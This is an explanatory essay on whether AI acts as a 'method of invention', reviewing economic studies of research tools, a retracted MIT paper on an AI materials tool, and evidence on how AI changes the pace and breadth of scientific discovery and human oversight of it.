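# AI as a method of invention: its effect on the pace of discovery and on human oversight

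## What a method of invention is, and what has to be judged

A method of invention is a tool or technique whose main use is to produce further inventions or discoveries. Microscopes and telescopes are examples. The economic historian Joel Mokyr also counts the university, since it changed how people organize research. Economists treat such tools separately from other inventions because most of their effect comes later, through what other people make with them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may also be a method of invention. Scientists use it as a research tool, and the companies that develop AI use it to develop more AI. Progress could therefore speed itself up, perhaps to a pace that people can't follow.

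### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches gave the idea its classic statement in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of why farmers in some American states took up hybrid seed so much earlier than farmers in others.

To make hybrid corn, a breeder fertilizes plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discards the weak offspring. The remaining inbred lines yield poorly, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigor, and some crosses outperform the original corn. G. H. Shull suggested the approach in 1908. It was little use to farmers, because the crossed seed had to grow on one of the feeble inbred parents, which made it scarce, awkward in size and expensive. In 1918 Donald F. Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed the double cross to solve this problem. The breeder crosses inbred line A with B and C with D, then crosses the two offspring with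 each other, so the seed for sale grows on a vigorous hybrid plant.

Breeders of hybrid corn had to repeat their work for each area, because growing seasons, insects and diseases differed and no single corn would do well everywhere. Griliches therefore described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing."

The wait between the method and its products was long and varied greatly by region. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6 percent of corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, but farmers elsewhere had no suitable hybrids to plant. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the availability of good hybrids in an area from the year they reached 10 percent of its corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. The lag, counted from the double cross, was therefore 18 years in the best case and more than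 30 in the worst.

Expected profit explains much of the order. Seed companies went first to the areas with the densest market for corn seed, and the public experiment stations of the Southeast produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. So the method limited what breeders could make, and within those limits markets and public research money determined what they made. Economists call these two sides the rate of discovery (how much people discover per unit of time) and its direction (which questions the discoveries are about).

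Griliches also left a standard way to describe how a new technique spreads. He fitted the share of acreage under hybrids, P, to a logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the ceiling, b is the speed of adoption and a sets the starting date. With b equal to 1 and a ceiling of 100 percent, an area takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Well below its ceiling, the curve is almost impossible to tell from unlimited exponential growth, so extrapolating from the first few years of a new tool can mislead.

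### Ordinary inventions and general-purpose technologies

Most inventions raise productivity growth only temporarily. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. The bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, and the effect faded once the market was full. If an invention raises output per hour by 10 percent and takes ten years to spread, growth runs about one percentage point a year faster for that decade and then drops back, leaving output per hour permanently 10 percent higher. A method of invention can increase the supply of such inventions. If it lets laboratories find them twice as often, growth stays higher for as long as the laboratories can keep up that pace, though good ideas may become harder to find.

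A general-purpose technology is different from a method of invention, though one tool can be both. In the standard economic account, published by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, such a technology has uses in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further innovation in the sectors that use it. The electric motor, for example, spread through factories, farms, shops and homes. Each new use gave manufacturers a reason to improve the motor, and each improvement made further uses worthwhile. But neither the makers nor the users of such a technology receive the full benefit of their own contributions, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected too little investment overall, and some of it in the wrong places.

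Many research tools are methods of invention without being general. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, changed how biomedical laboratories work but has no use in aircraft design. Optical lenses were both general and a method of invention. They were used in spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they opened new fields of science.

### The case for deep learning

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, asked where AI falls on these two scales. They answered separately for different kinds of AI:

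| | Narrow use | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms for one field, such as those that process brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot repeats a programmed task in a controlled setting. A better robot makes cars cheaper but doesn't much change the work of designing them. The three economists saw robotics mainly as a way to automate production, though they allowed for exceptions such as robotic space probes. They thought symbolic systems, which manipulate symbols according to logical rules, had stalled.

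Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers and changes the weights to reduce the error. The trained network can then make predictions, a step that slows research in many fields. The start-up Atomwise, for example, used neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active and so might make promising drugs. Much research is a search of this kind, in which every attempt takes skilled labor, and inexpensive predictions lower the cost of each attempt. No drug found with these methods had reached the market when Cockburn and colleagues wrote, so the Atomwise example shows how prediction can help research but not how much.

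Cockburn, Henderson and Stern counted papers and patents to see whether the pattern of research fitted their argument. In the published version (2019), their keyword search of a large index of scientific literature returned 98,124 publications. They assigned each to robotics, symbolic systems, learning or general AI according to the keywords it matched, and dropped those that combined fields. Of the 95,840 left, about 61 percent were on learning, 22 percent on robotics and 12 percent on symbolic systems.

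The shift they date to 2009 is the spread of learning methods from computer science to other fields. Papers in which researchers in other fields used these methods more than doubled in about seven years, to just under half of all AI publications. Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, the number of learning papers rose from 231 to 516 in medicine and from 271 to 970 in neuroscience. It barely grew in physics, from 343 to 388, and fell by three in mathematics.

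This is decent evidence that learning methods spread widely, which is the general-purpose half of the claim. It is weak evidence for the other half, because a count of papers that use a tool does not show whether the tool made the research faster or better. The 13,615 patents in the sample also followed a different pattern. Robotics still led them at the end of 2014, though learning patents had begun to increase.

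The keyword list also sorts some terms oddly. It puts "natural language processing" under symbolic systems, although neural networks now do most of that work, and it puts "logic theorist," the name of a famous early symbolic program, under learning. Such choices affect how general AI appears. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compared several ways of identifying AI patents from 1990 to 2019. It measured how evenly later patents from different technical fields cited the patents in each set. The set found by keyword searches scored as the most general, but patents as a whole scored higher than the AI groups did.

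Cockburn and colleagues also predicted that firms would race for data in each field, duplicate one another's effort and then shut out latecomers, leaving the data split into private pools that no researcher could combine. They expected this because the basic algorithms of deep learning were public, but their performance depends on training data, which a company can keep to itself. They recommended policies that encourage data sharing, though they admitted that many new firms were still entering at the time. Their list of scarce inputs omits computing power, which has since become central.

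### A test of the label

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, applied a stricter test of whether AI deserves to be called a method of invention. They found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018 that mentioned neural networks or related terms. The number grew fast in nearly every field, but from a very low base. In 2018 such work made up 2.6 percent of papers in technology, about 1 percent in the physical sciences and 0.3 percent in the life sciences.

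They then compared health-science papers that used neural networks with papers that did not, allowing for differences such as team size and journal. The neural-network papers received about 10 percent more citations on average, and their citation counts varied more. They were also 18.6 percent less novel by one measure, which counts a paper as novel if its reference list pairs two journals that no earlier paper had paired and later papers use the pairing again. Researchers seemed to be using neural networks to go deeper into established lines of work. These findings are correlations, and the data end in 2018, before the AI systems now in use.

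Bianchini and colleagues called AI an "emerging general method of invention." They avoided "general-purpose" because AI was still used in only a small share of science, and because they thought it was unsettled whether AI is a general-purpose technology. In the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence in science* (2025), Bianchini and other co-authors reported a more positive result. AI was generally associated with more novelty and impact, although some fields showed no gain and a few did worse.

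Baily and colleagues concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. A year later, in *Generative AI* (2026), the same economists still saw great uncertainty about when its economic effects would arrive and how large they would be. Classifying generative AI this way identifies the kind of effect to look for, but not its size.

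### How developers build AI, and how they measure it

The neural networks in those early studies mostly did one task each. Today's leading models are much broader, and developers build them in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is called a base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text that the developers kept out of training, so lower is better. It is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 1, and a model that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 2. Losses are comparable only on the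 same test text, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to any particular new skill.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests or another model. Training strengthens whatever the grader scores well, so flawed grading can produce a flawed model.

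Both stages need computing power, or compute, which developers count in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token. Pretraining a network with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. Nobody has enough compute to try every idea at that scale, so researchers test changes on smaller models and then try the promising ones on larger models. Much of AI research consists of such experiments, and the supply of compute limits how many a laboratory can run.

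An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. A person sets a goal. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent that can edit code and launch experiments can do part of the work of developing AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human work.

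Once most models score near 100 percent on a test, it no longer separates them, so researchers need a measure that outlasts any single test to compare models over time. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch index's points have no natural unit, so a ten-point rise need not mean twice the practical gain of a five-point rise.

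Oversight means both understanding a research process and exercising informed control over it. A manager who can cancel an experiment without knowing what it is for lacks oversight, as does an expert who understands the experiment but has no power to stop it. Cockburn and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty when they imagined a deep learning system that works out the double helix of DNA from X-ray data at almost no cost. Someone with a broader grasp of biology would probably still have to notice that the structure suggests how heredity works. If results arrive faster than people can do that kind of thinking, an oversight gap opens, meaning that the research gets less oversight than it needs.

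### The questions, in order

1. What has AI done so far to the rate and direction of scientific discovery? Adoption figures alone cannot answer this.
2. Which steps in research remain slow when AI speeds up the others, and how much of the gain do they cancel?
3. When AI does part of the work of developing AI, does each improvement make the next one come sooner, or does the effect die out?
4. How fast are AI capabilities growing now, compared with a stated earlier period, and how much of the change comes from AI's own contribution?
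5. Can people understand and control research at that speed, with or without AI to help them check it?
6. If they cannot, who should slow the work down, on what evidence, and who verifies that they have done so?

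## How to measure what a research tool does to discovery

Comparing a tool's users with non-users usually gives the wrong answer about whether the tool speeds up research, because researchers choose their tools. A laboratory with a large grant can buy a new instrument early, and an able scientist may hear of it sooner and get more out of it. Both would have published more than their colleagues anyway, so the comparison attributes the effects of money and talent to the tool. This error is called selection bias.

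When economists compare researchers who use a tool with those who don't, they can adjust for differences such as team size, but not for ambition or skill at choosing problems, which no database records. The comparison can make the tool look better than it is if more ambitious researchers are more likely to adopt it, or worse than it is if laboratories turn to it because their old methods have stopped working.

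### Difference-in-differences

A lottery for access would solve the problem, but few owners of a valuable tool will hold one. The next best option is a sudden change in access that researchers neither chose nor foresaw, and that reached only some of them. Economists can then use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how research output changed in the group that gained access with how it changed in the group that did not.

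Suppose a company unexpectedly lets one group of laboratories use its patented microscope for free. The numbers here are invented:

| | Papers per laboratory, year before | Papers per laboratory, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained access | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Did not gain access | 6 | 8 | +2 |

After the change, the laboratories with access to the microscope publish seven more papers than the others, but they were already four ahead. Their output rose by five papers from the previous year, while the other laboratories' output rose by two. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an effect of three papers. Without the microscope, the laboratories with access would have published 12 papers instead of 15, so access raised their output by 25 percent.

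That answer assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new access, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If both would instead have grown by the same *percentage*, the first group would have gone from 10 papers to 13.3, and the effect would be only 12.5 percent. Nothing in the table shows which version is right. Economists therefore check whether the two groups followed the same trend over several earlier years. They also check whether researchers expected the change, because those who expect free access next year may postpone projects, which lowers the "before" figure and exaggerates the effect.

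### What happens when restrictions are lifted

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco technology inserted genes that made mice prone to cancer and other diseases, and Cre-lox cut and pasted DNA to switch off genes in chosen tissues. Engineered mice are a narrow method of invention, but biomedical researchers could not easily do without them. To use the mice legally, university scientists had to report to DuPont every year, accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues, and promise the company a share of revenue from any commercial product. Developing a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

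The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated an end to most of these conditions, for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. A short standard license replaced the old contract, and the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory supplied the mice. However, the Cre-lox agreement between DuPont and the NIH covered only noncommercial research.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used these agreements as a natural experiment. The comparison group consisted mainly of "knock-out" mice, which scientists make by deleting a gene. The University of Utah held the patent on that method but never enforced it, so access to knock-out mice stayed the same throughout. Researchers who use a strain normally cite its founding paper, so yearly citations to that paper roughly measure how much research used the mouse. The sample held 2,171 founding papers, and the agreements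 affected 130 of them.

Citations to the affected papers rose by 30 percent relative to the comparison group, excluding the first two years to allow time for new work to be published. The gain was 22 percent over the next three years and 43 percent after that. A backlog of postponed projects would have produced a burst followed by a decline.

The research also became more varied. Citations from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before rose by 38 percent, while those from earlier users rose by 13 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Murray and colleagues also found that keywords new to a given mouse rose by 26 percent among the citing papers, while familiar ones did not rise. A comparison group matters here because new keywords normally become rarer as a founding paper ages and later work covers the same ground. *Do intellectual property protections close off new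 research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) includes a chart of papers from 1992–94 that shows this decline continuing for knock-out mice while Cre-lox and Onco mice gained new keywords.

The two agreements removed different obstacles, and different kinds of research grew afterward. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. After their agreement, citations in basic-science journals rose by 120 percent, while those in applied journals did not change. Scientists could already get Onco mice because the Jackson Laboratory distributed them in defiance of DuPont, but they risked a lawsuit, especially for work close to a product. After the Onco agreement, citations in applied journals rose by 57 percent, while those in basic-science journals showed no significant change. The Cre-lox results rest on only 28 founding papers.

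The 30 percent could be too high for two reasons. The year-by-year estimates from before the agreements show no earlier rise, but they are imprecise, so there may have been one. Some scientists had also been using the mice against their universities' rules, so part of the increase may be people disclosing work they would previously have kept quiet about.

In the journal version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against the usual argument for restrictions, which is that nobody will make new tools without them. The finding is reassuring about academic scientists, who have other reasons to make mice, but less informative about companies that must recover their costs.

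Access depends on more than price and permission. A cell line may be free in principle but sit badly labeled in one scientist's freezer. Biological resource centers are public collections that store such materials, verify their identity, and ship them to anyone qualified to use them. Selection bias makes the centers' effect hard to measure, because the materials they hold tend to come from the most important discoveries.

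In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern separated the effect of depositing a research material in a biological resource center from the importance of the discovery itself. They studied materials that moved into a center because of outside events, not because a scientist chose to deposit them. The papers describing these materials had already been published, so Furman and Stern could compare citations to each paper before and after the move, and compare both with citations to similar papers. They found that deposit increased the use of a discovery beyond what its importance would explain. This result is about the amount of later research, and a rise in citations does not by itself show that the later work was more varied.

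### A restriction that lasted two years

The sequencing of the human genome allows a test in the other direction, because some of the knowledge was briefly closed while the rest was open. The public Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, sequenced the genome between 1999 and 2001 and sold access to its data. Academics could use the data freely for noncommercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a license. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year rather than wait for the public project, which everyone knew would release the same genes by 2003.

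Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked the 1,682 genes that Celera held for a time, about 6 percent of the total. By 2009 these genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

Selection explains part of that gap. The public project had first sequenced genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams could see this because Celera's genes had attracted fewer papers even before anyone sequenced them. When she accounted for those earlier papers, the gap shrank to between 20 and 30 percent.

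She then ran two stricter tests. One followed each gene over time and found that publications about it rose in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. The other compared only Celera's genes, of which 1,047 became public in 2002 and 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but the share of the later group with a known link to some trait or disease stayed about where the earlier group's had been a year before. The extra year of restriction seems to have delayed knowledge about these genes by a year, and researchers had still not caught up in 2009.

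Williams's four outcomes don't measure variety, but they do show a change of direction, since researchers worked more on the genes they could use freely. This shift creates a problem for her estimate of the quantity of research. Suppose that researchers would have written 50 papers on each of two groups of genes, and a license fee leads them to move ten papers from the first group to the second. The first group now has 40 papers and the second has 60. Compared with the second, the first appears to have lost a third of its research, yet the total is still 100. A comparison between genes can't separate research that never happened from research that went elsewhere, and the same doubt applies to the comparison between mice. Such studies give firmer evidence about the direction of discovery than about its overall rate.

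Williams is also cautious about drawing policy conclusions from her result. The public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. If Celera's hope of profit led to the whole genome being sequenced even a year or two sooner, the world may have gained from its entry while losing from its restrictions. She suggests that a lump-sum payment for Celera's data might have secured the earlier sequence without the restrictions.

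### When a device does the specialist's job

Tracking researchers instead of genes or mice avoids some of the displacement problem, because it includes their papers on any subject they turn to. Furman and Teodoridis (2020) did this in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* for a tool not designed for research.

Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox game console, on November 4, 2010. The same day, a maker of electronics kits offered a prize for software that would let other machines read the sensor. Microsoft threatened to involve law enforcement. A Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won the prize a week later, and Microsoft soon dropped its objections. Researchers suddenly had a $150 device that tracked movement in three dimensions. Until then they had used cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000, or ordinary cameras, and had written their own software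 to clean up the images and work out what had moved.

Furman and Teodoridis used a large database of engineering and computer science papers to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after. They matched researchers who had already published on motion sensing with similar researchers who had not. The motion-sensing researchers' output rose 6 percent, from 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while the matched group's fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The simple before-and-after figure therefore understates the effect, which is estimated at 9 percent in the full model.

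For outsiders, the estimated gain is 65 percent, with output rising from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68 while their matches' output fell from 1.09 to 1.02. This estimate deserves much less trust because Furman and Teodoridis defined outsiders as people who began publishing on motion sensing only after the Kinect appeared, so everyone in the group had been energetic enough to enter a new field. Their matches also had to have published after the launch, but not in a field that was new to them. The definition of the group therefore reintroduces selection bias. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers removes the purely mechanical part of the gain and lowers it to 36 percent, but the outsiders' careers may have been taking off anyway.

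To measure variety, they used a program that sorts paper summaries into about 50 topics according to the words they share. The number of topics an insider covered in a year rose by 5 percent relative to the matches, and the number an outsider covered rose by 43 percent. The same caution applies to the 43 percent figure. The most independent sign of entry is the share of authors new to the database who had a motion-sensing paper in their first year, which was about 1 percent up to 2010 and 2.5 percent in 2014.

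Newcomers arrived after both the mouse agreements and the Kinect, though for somewhat different reasons. The agreements removed a legal and financial barrier for scientists who already knew how to use a mouse. The Kinect also removed a skill barrier, since a novice could now collect data that had once required a specialist programmer. It is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the lower skill requirement and how much from the lower price, because both changed on the same day. Furman and Teodoridis argue that skill mattered more, which is plausible for established vision laboratories, where a camera was a small part of the budget. But for outsiders with a passing idea, the difference between $150 and $10,000 could easily have determined whether they pursued it.

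Among the insiders, those who had concentrated most on motion sensing broadened their research the most, even though a toy could now do what they had spent years learning. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that the field had moved from how to capture shape and motion to what to do with them. Another adapted methods from computer vision to diagnose malaria and identify tumors. Academics can choose their own tasks, so when a machine takes over one part of the job, they can move to another.

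The study's main sample, however, includes only people who published both before and after the Kinect's launch, so it would leave out any specialist whom the Kinect pushed out of research altogether. The study therefore shows only that the experts who stayed in research did well.

The mouse agreements also changed the value of expertise, though less visibly. Scientists who had made a Cre-lox mouse often asked to be named as coauthors in return for supplying it. Their bargaining power must have shrunk once the Jackson Laboratory would send the mouse to anyone. In both cases, knowing how to produce the input became less scarce, and having a good question to study with it probably became more valuable, although neither study measures that increase in value directly.

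### Where this leaves studies of AI

These designs need a group of researchers who do not get the tool. When a company releases an AI model to the public, nearly everyone gets it on the same day, so economists compare heavy users with light ones instead, which brings back the original problem. The method is also slow. Murray and colleagues had to allow two years for the effects of their shock to appear in published papers, and by then an AI model is several generations out of date.

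A company that gives its scientists an AI tool in stages could avoid both difficulties. The scientists still waiting for the tool form the comparison group, and results appear in the company's internal records long before they appear in journals. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper describing such a rollout. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* reported on 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, patent filings rose by 39 percent and product innovation rose by 17 percent. The paper also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while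 the bottom third gained little.

The paper spread quickly. Random assignment dealt with selection bias, the outcomes ranged from discovery to product, and the finding about top scientists was relevant to a current debate about who gains from AI. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, publicly praised it.

In January 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported, a computer scientist with experience in materials science brought doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor. He asked how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not resolve his questions and took them to MIT, which began a review. In May 2025 the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the public archive where the paper had appeared and the journal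 considering it to withdraw the paper. MIT cited student privacy in not publishing the review's findings, so the details of what was wrong are not public.

The figures are not usable as evidence, even with a warning attached. A study with a flawed comparison group can still be informative, because readers can judge which way the flaw pushes the result and discount it, as with the Kinect outsiders. Readers can't do that here, because they have no reason to trust that the data describe real scientists using a real tool. The estimate of 44 percent is no better than a number someone made up, so any forecast or literature review that relies on it needs to be redone without it. The paper's collapse is not evidence that AI is useless in a materials laboratory, either.

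The episode also shows that randomization and difference-in-differences guard against unfair comparisons but not against unreliable data. The older studies drew mostly on citation databases and public gene records, which other researchers can obtain and recount. Evidence about AI inside companies usually comes from private records. Before relying on such a study, a reader should check whether the company has confirmed that the experiment took place and whether anyone other than the author has seen the data.

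## What AI has done to the rate and direction of science

Much research is a search through a vast number of combinations for the few that work. A chemist, for example, may want a molecule that binds to a particular protein. If a molecule can include or leave out each of 20 building blocks, there are more than a million possibilities, and real searches can run to billions. Nobody can test them all, so a lot depends on which ones the chemist tests first.

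### Prioritized search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this kind of search in two stages, prediction and testing. A prediction tool gives each candidate a probability of success, q, and ranks the candidates from highest to lowest. The tool may be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI system. The researcher then tests down the list and stops at the first success, or when the next test is no longer worth its cost. If a success is worth 1 and a test costs c, that happens when q falls below c.

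The chance of finding a success within the first n tests is:

F(n) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

A better tool raises the probabilities near the top of the list, so F rises sooner. The researcher is more likely to find something and usually needs fewer tests to find it.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, 10 of them work, and a laboratory can afford 50 tests. Suppose also that an AI tool's top 50 candidates include five of the ten that work. These numbers are invented:

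| | Random order | AI ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 50 tested | 0.5 on average | 5 |
| Chance of at least one success | 40 percent | 100 percent |
| Average number of tests to reach the first success | 91, if the budget allowed | 8.5 |

Nine out of ten of the tool's top candidates fail, but testing them yields ten times as many successes as testing at random for the same money. The tool can also make an unprofitable project worthwhile. If a test costs 2 percent of the value of a success, testing random candidates loses money on average, because each has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding. The tool's top 50 are worth testing because each has a 10 percent chance.

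Now suppose the tool can rank 100,000 candidates as easily as 1,000. The laboratory can still run only 50 tests, so it could not find more than 50 successes even if the tool never made a mistake. If one test in ten succeeds, it finds five. To find more, it has to run more tests, so testing is now the constraint. Better prediction has also made each extra test ten times as valuable, because it yields a tenth of a success on average instead of a hundredth, provided the tool can keep supplying candidates that good. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not arrive without heavy investment in testing.

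The speed of each test matters too. A laboratory that tests one candidate at a time can stop at the first success, which in the example takes 8.5 tests on average. If each test lasts a year, testing in sequence takes too long, so the laboratory runs many tests at once and pays for all of them. The model therefore has two stable arrangements: slow tests run in parallel and fast tests run in sequence. Better AI may not be enough to move a laboratory from the first to the second, because it must also buy new equipment and reorganize its work. This is one argument for public spending on "self-driving" laboratories, where robots test the AI's predictions and the results go straight back into the prediction tool. Canada made one of its largest ever federal research grants for this purpose in 2023.

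### Why a faster search can be a narrower one

In the example, five working candidates are among the 950 the tool ranked low. Each of the 950 has only about a 0.5 percent chance of success, so no sensible laboratory would test them. But those five may be just as good as the five the tool found. The tool learned from past results, so it predicts best in areas scientists have already studied heavily, and the successes it misses are more likely to be in areas with little data. If everyone follows the ranking, new data will come mostly from the well-studied areas, and the tool will improve only there.

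*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) calls this pull toward data-rich subjects the streetlight effect, a common name among economists. A laboratory can resist it by testing some unpromising candidates just to collect data, which Agrawal and colleagues allow for in an extension of their model. But the laboratory bears the whole cost of those tests, while some of the benefit goes to others who use the improved predictions.

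How far scientists venture also depends on how capable the AI is. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) represents questions as points on a line, where neighboring questions have similar answers and scientists have already answered some of them. The AI can answer any question between two known answers if the gap is no wider than its reach, but it can't go past the last known answer. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 mg and at 50 mg, the AI can work out its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. In this model, the AI's users are people making practical decisions, such as what dose to give, and scientists choose their research according to how much it will improve those decisions.

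If research costs almost nothing and units are chosen to keep the algebra simple, a discovery at distance d beyond existing knowledge is worth d − d²/6 without AI. The first term is the range of new questions the discovery helps with, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains about the questions in between. The best distance is 3, which gives a value of 1.5. With AI, a discovery within the tool's reach is worth the full d, because the AI answers all the questions in between.

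| AI's reach | Value of a discovery at the edge of that reach | Best value without using the AI | Distance the scientist chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

In Gans's model, scientists ignore the weakest AI. With the middling one, they choose a discovery at a distance of 2 from existing knowledge instead of 3, so that the AI can connect the two. Only the strongest AI leads them further than they would go without it. Gans does not regard the shorter step as a loss, since decision-makers get perfect answers over the whole interval. The middle case disappears if research is expensive enough. A second model, *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), has a similar pattern. AI with limited coverage encourages incremental research and may hold back the supply of new ideas, while AI with broad coverage encourages exploration and speeds long-run growth.

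Both models assume that AI can only fill gaps, which is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics.

Bazzichi and colleagues find the opposite order. In their model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas, and they choose how different those ideas should be. Thomas Edison, for instance, developed home electric lighting by combining his bulb with the way companies already distributed gas. Distant combinations fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. AI takes over a share of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations, so as that share grows, firms at first try more of them. But AI also helps their competitors. A successful firm has a monopoly only until the next innovation displaces it, and that happens sooner when everyone innovates faster. Under some conditions, once automation passes a certain level, this threat outweighs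 AI's help, and firms turn to safer, incremental work. Knowledge may still grow faster for a while, because the smaller advances come more often.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to. Gans's scientists earn rewards for being useful, while the firms in the other model earn profits until a rival overtakes them, so one model could apply to universities and the other to industry. The models also measure AI differently, one by how wide a gap it can fill and the other by how many research tasks it does. Neither includes an estimate of where current AI falls on its scale.

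### What AI users publish

The best-known evidence comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers had used AI. Measured against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 on F1, which combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that were flagged. If both shares were 0.875, one in eight flagged papers would be a mistake and the model would miss one in eight AI papers. Random errors of this kind make differences between AI papers and other papers look smaller.

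Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. They also became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22 percent fall in engagement between scientists.

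A field can produce more papers while covering fewer topics. If 100 scientists go from writing one paper each on 100 topics to writing three each on 95 topics, each scientist is more productive, but the average topic has more than three times as many papers and five topics are no longer studied.

The threefold difference in output is not a believable estimate of what AI does for a scientist. Selection bias alone would produce some of it. Any comparison of this type also inflates the difference because scientists who write more papers have more chances to be counted as AI users. If AI had no effect and 5 percent of papers used it at random, a scientist who wrote two papers would have about a 10 percent chance of being counted as a user, while one who wrote 20 would have a 64 percent chance. Users would then look far more productive than everyone else.

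The evidence that AI narrows research topics is somewhat stronger. Talent and money explain why someone writes more papers, but they don't obviously explain why the papers cluster. The choice of subject might, because AI spreads first in subjects with large data sets, and those may already have been more tightly focused. The 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics is a small but reasonable warning sign, and whether AI caused it still needs to be tested.

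Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI by giving AI systems the same task directly. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), AI systems proposed research ideas starting from five published papers. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas had a research question absent from those papers. Most of the other novelty came from applying new methods, or new combinations of methods, to the existing questions. In computer science, physics, chemistry and similar fields, the ideas almost always kept an existing question, while new questions were much more common in sociology and business.

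That result fits the streetlight story, but it has limits. A language model was used to classify questions as new, and an instruction to build on five papers encourages ideas close to those papers. Most human papers probably don't address a new question either.

### Evidence that AI papers are more creative

Bazzichi and colleagues, citing Bianchini and co-authors (2026), note that there is no general consensus about AI's effects on science. One study of more than a million papers, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026), points in the opposite direction from Hao's. It defined a creative paper as one that is both novel and influential, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the top tenth for creativity. That is a big difference, since only about 10 percent of all papers are in that group.

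The kind of creativity depended on how scientists used AI. Papers that applied an existing AI model as a tool did best on unusual combinations of earlier knowledge. Papers that adapted a model to the problem did relatively better on introducing new phrases, a measure meant to capture new concepts. Ding and colleagues conclude that AI used as a tool mostly helps scientists search among existing ideas.

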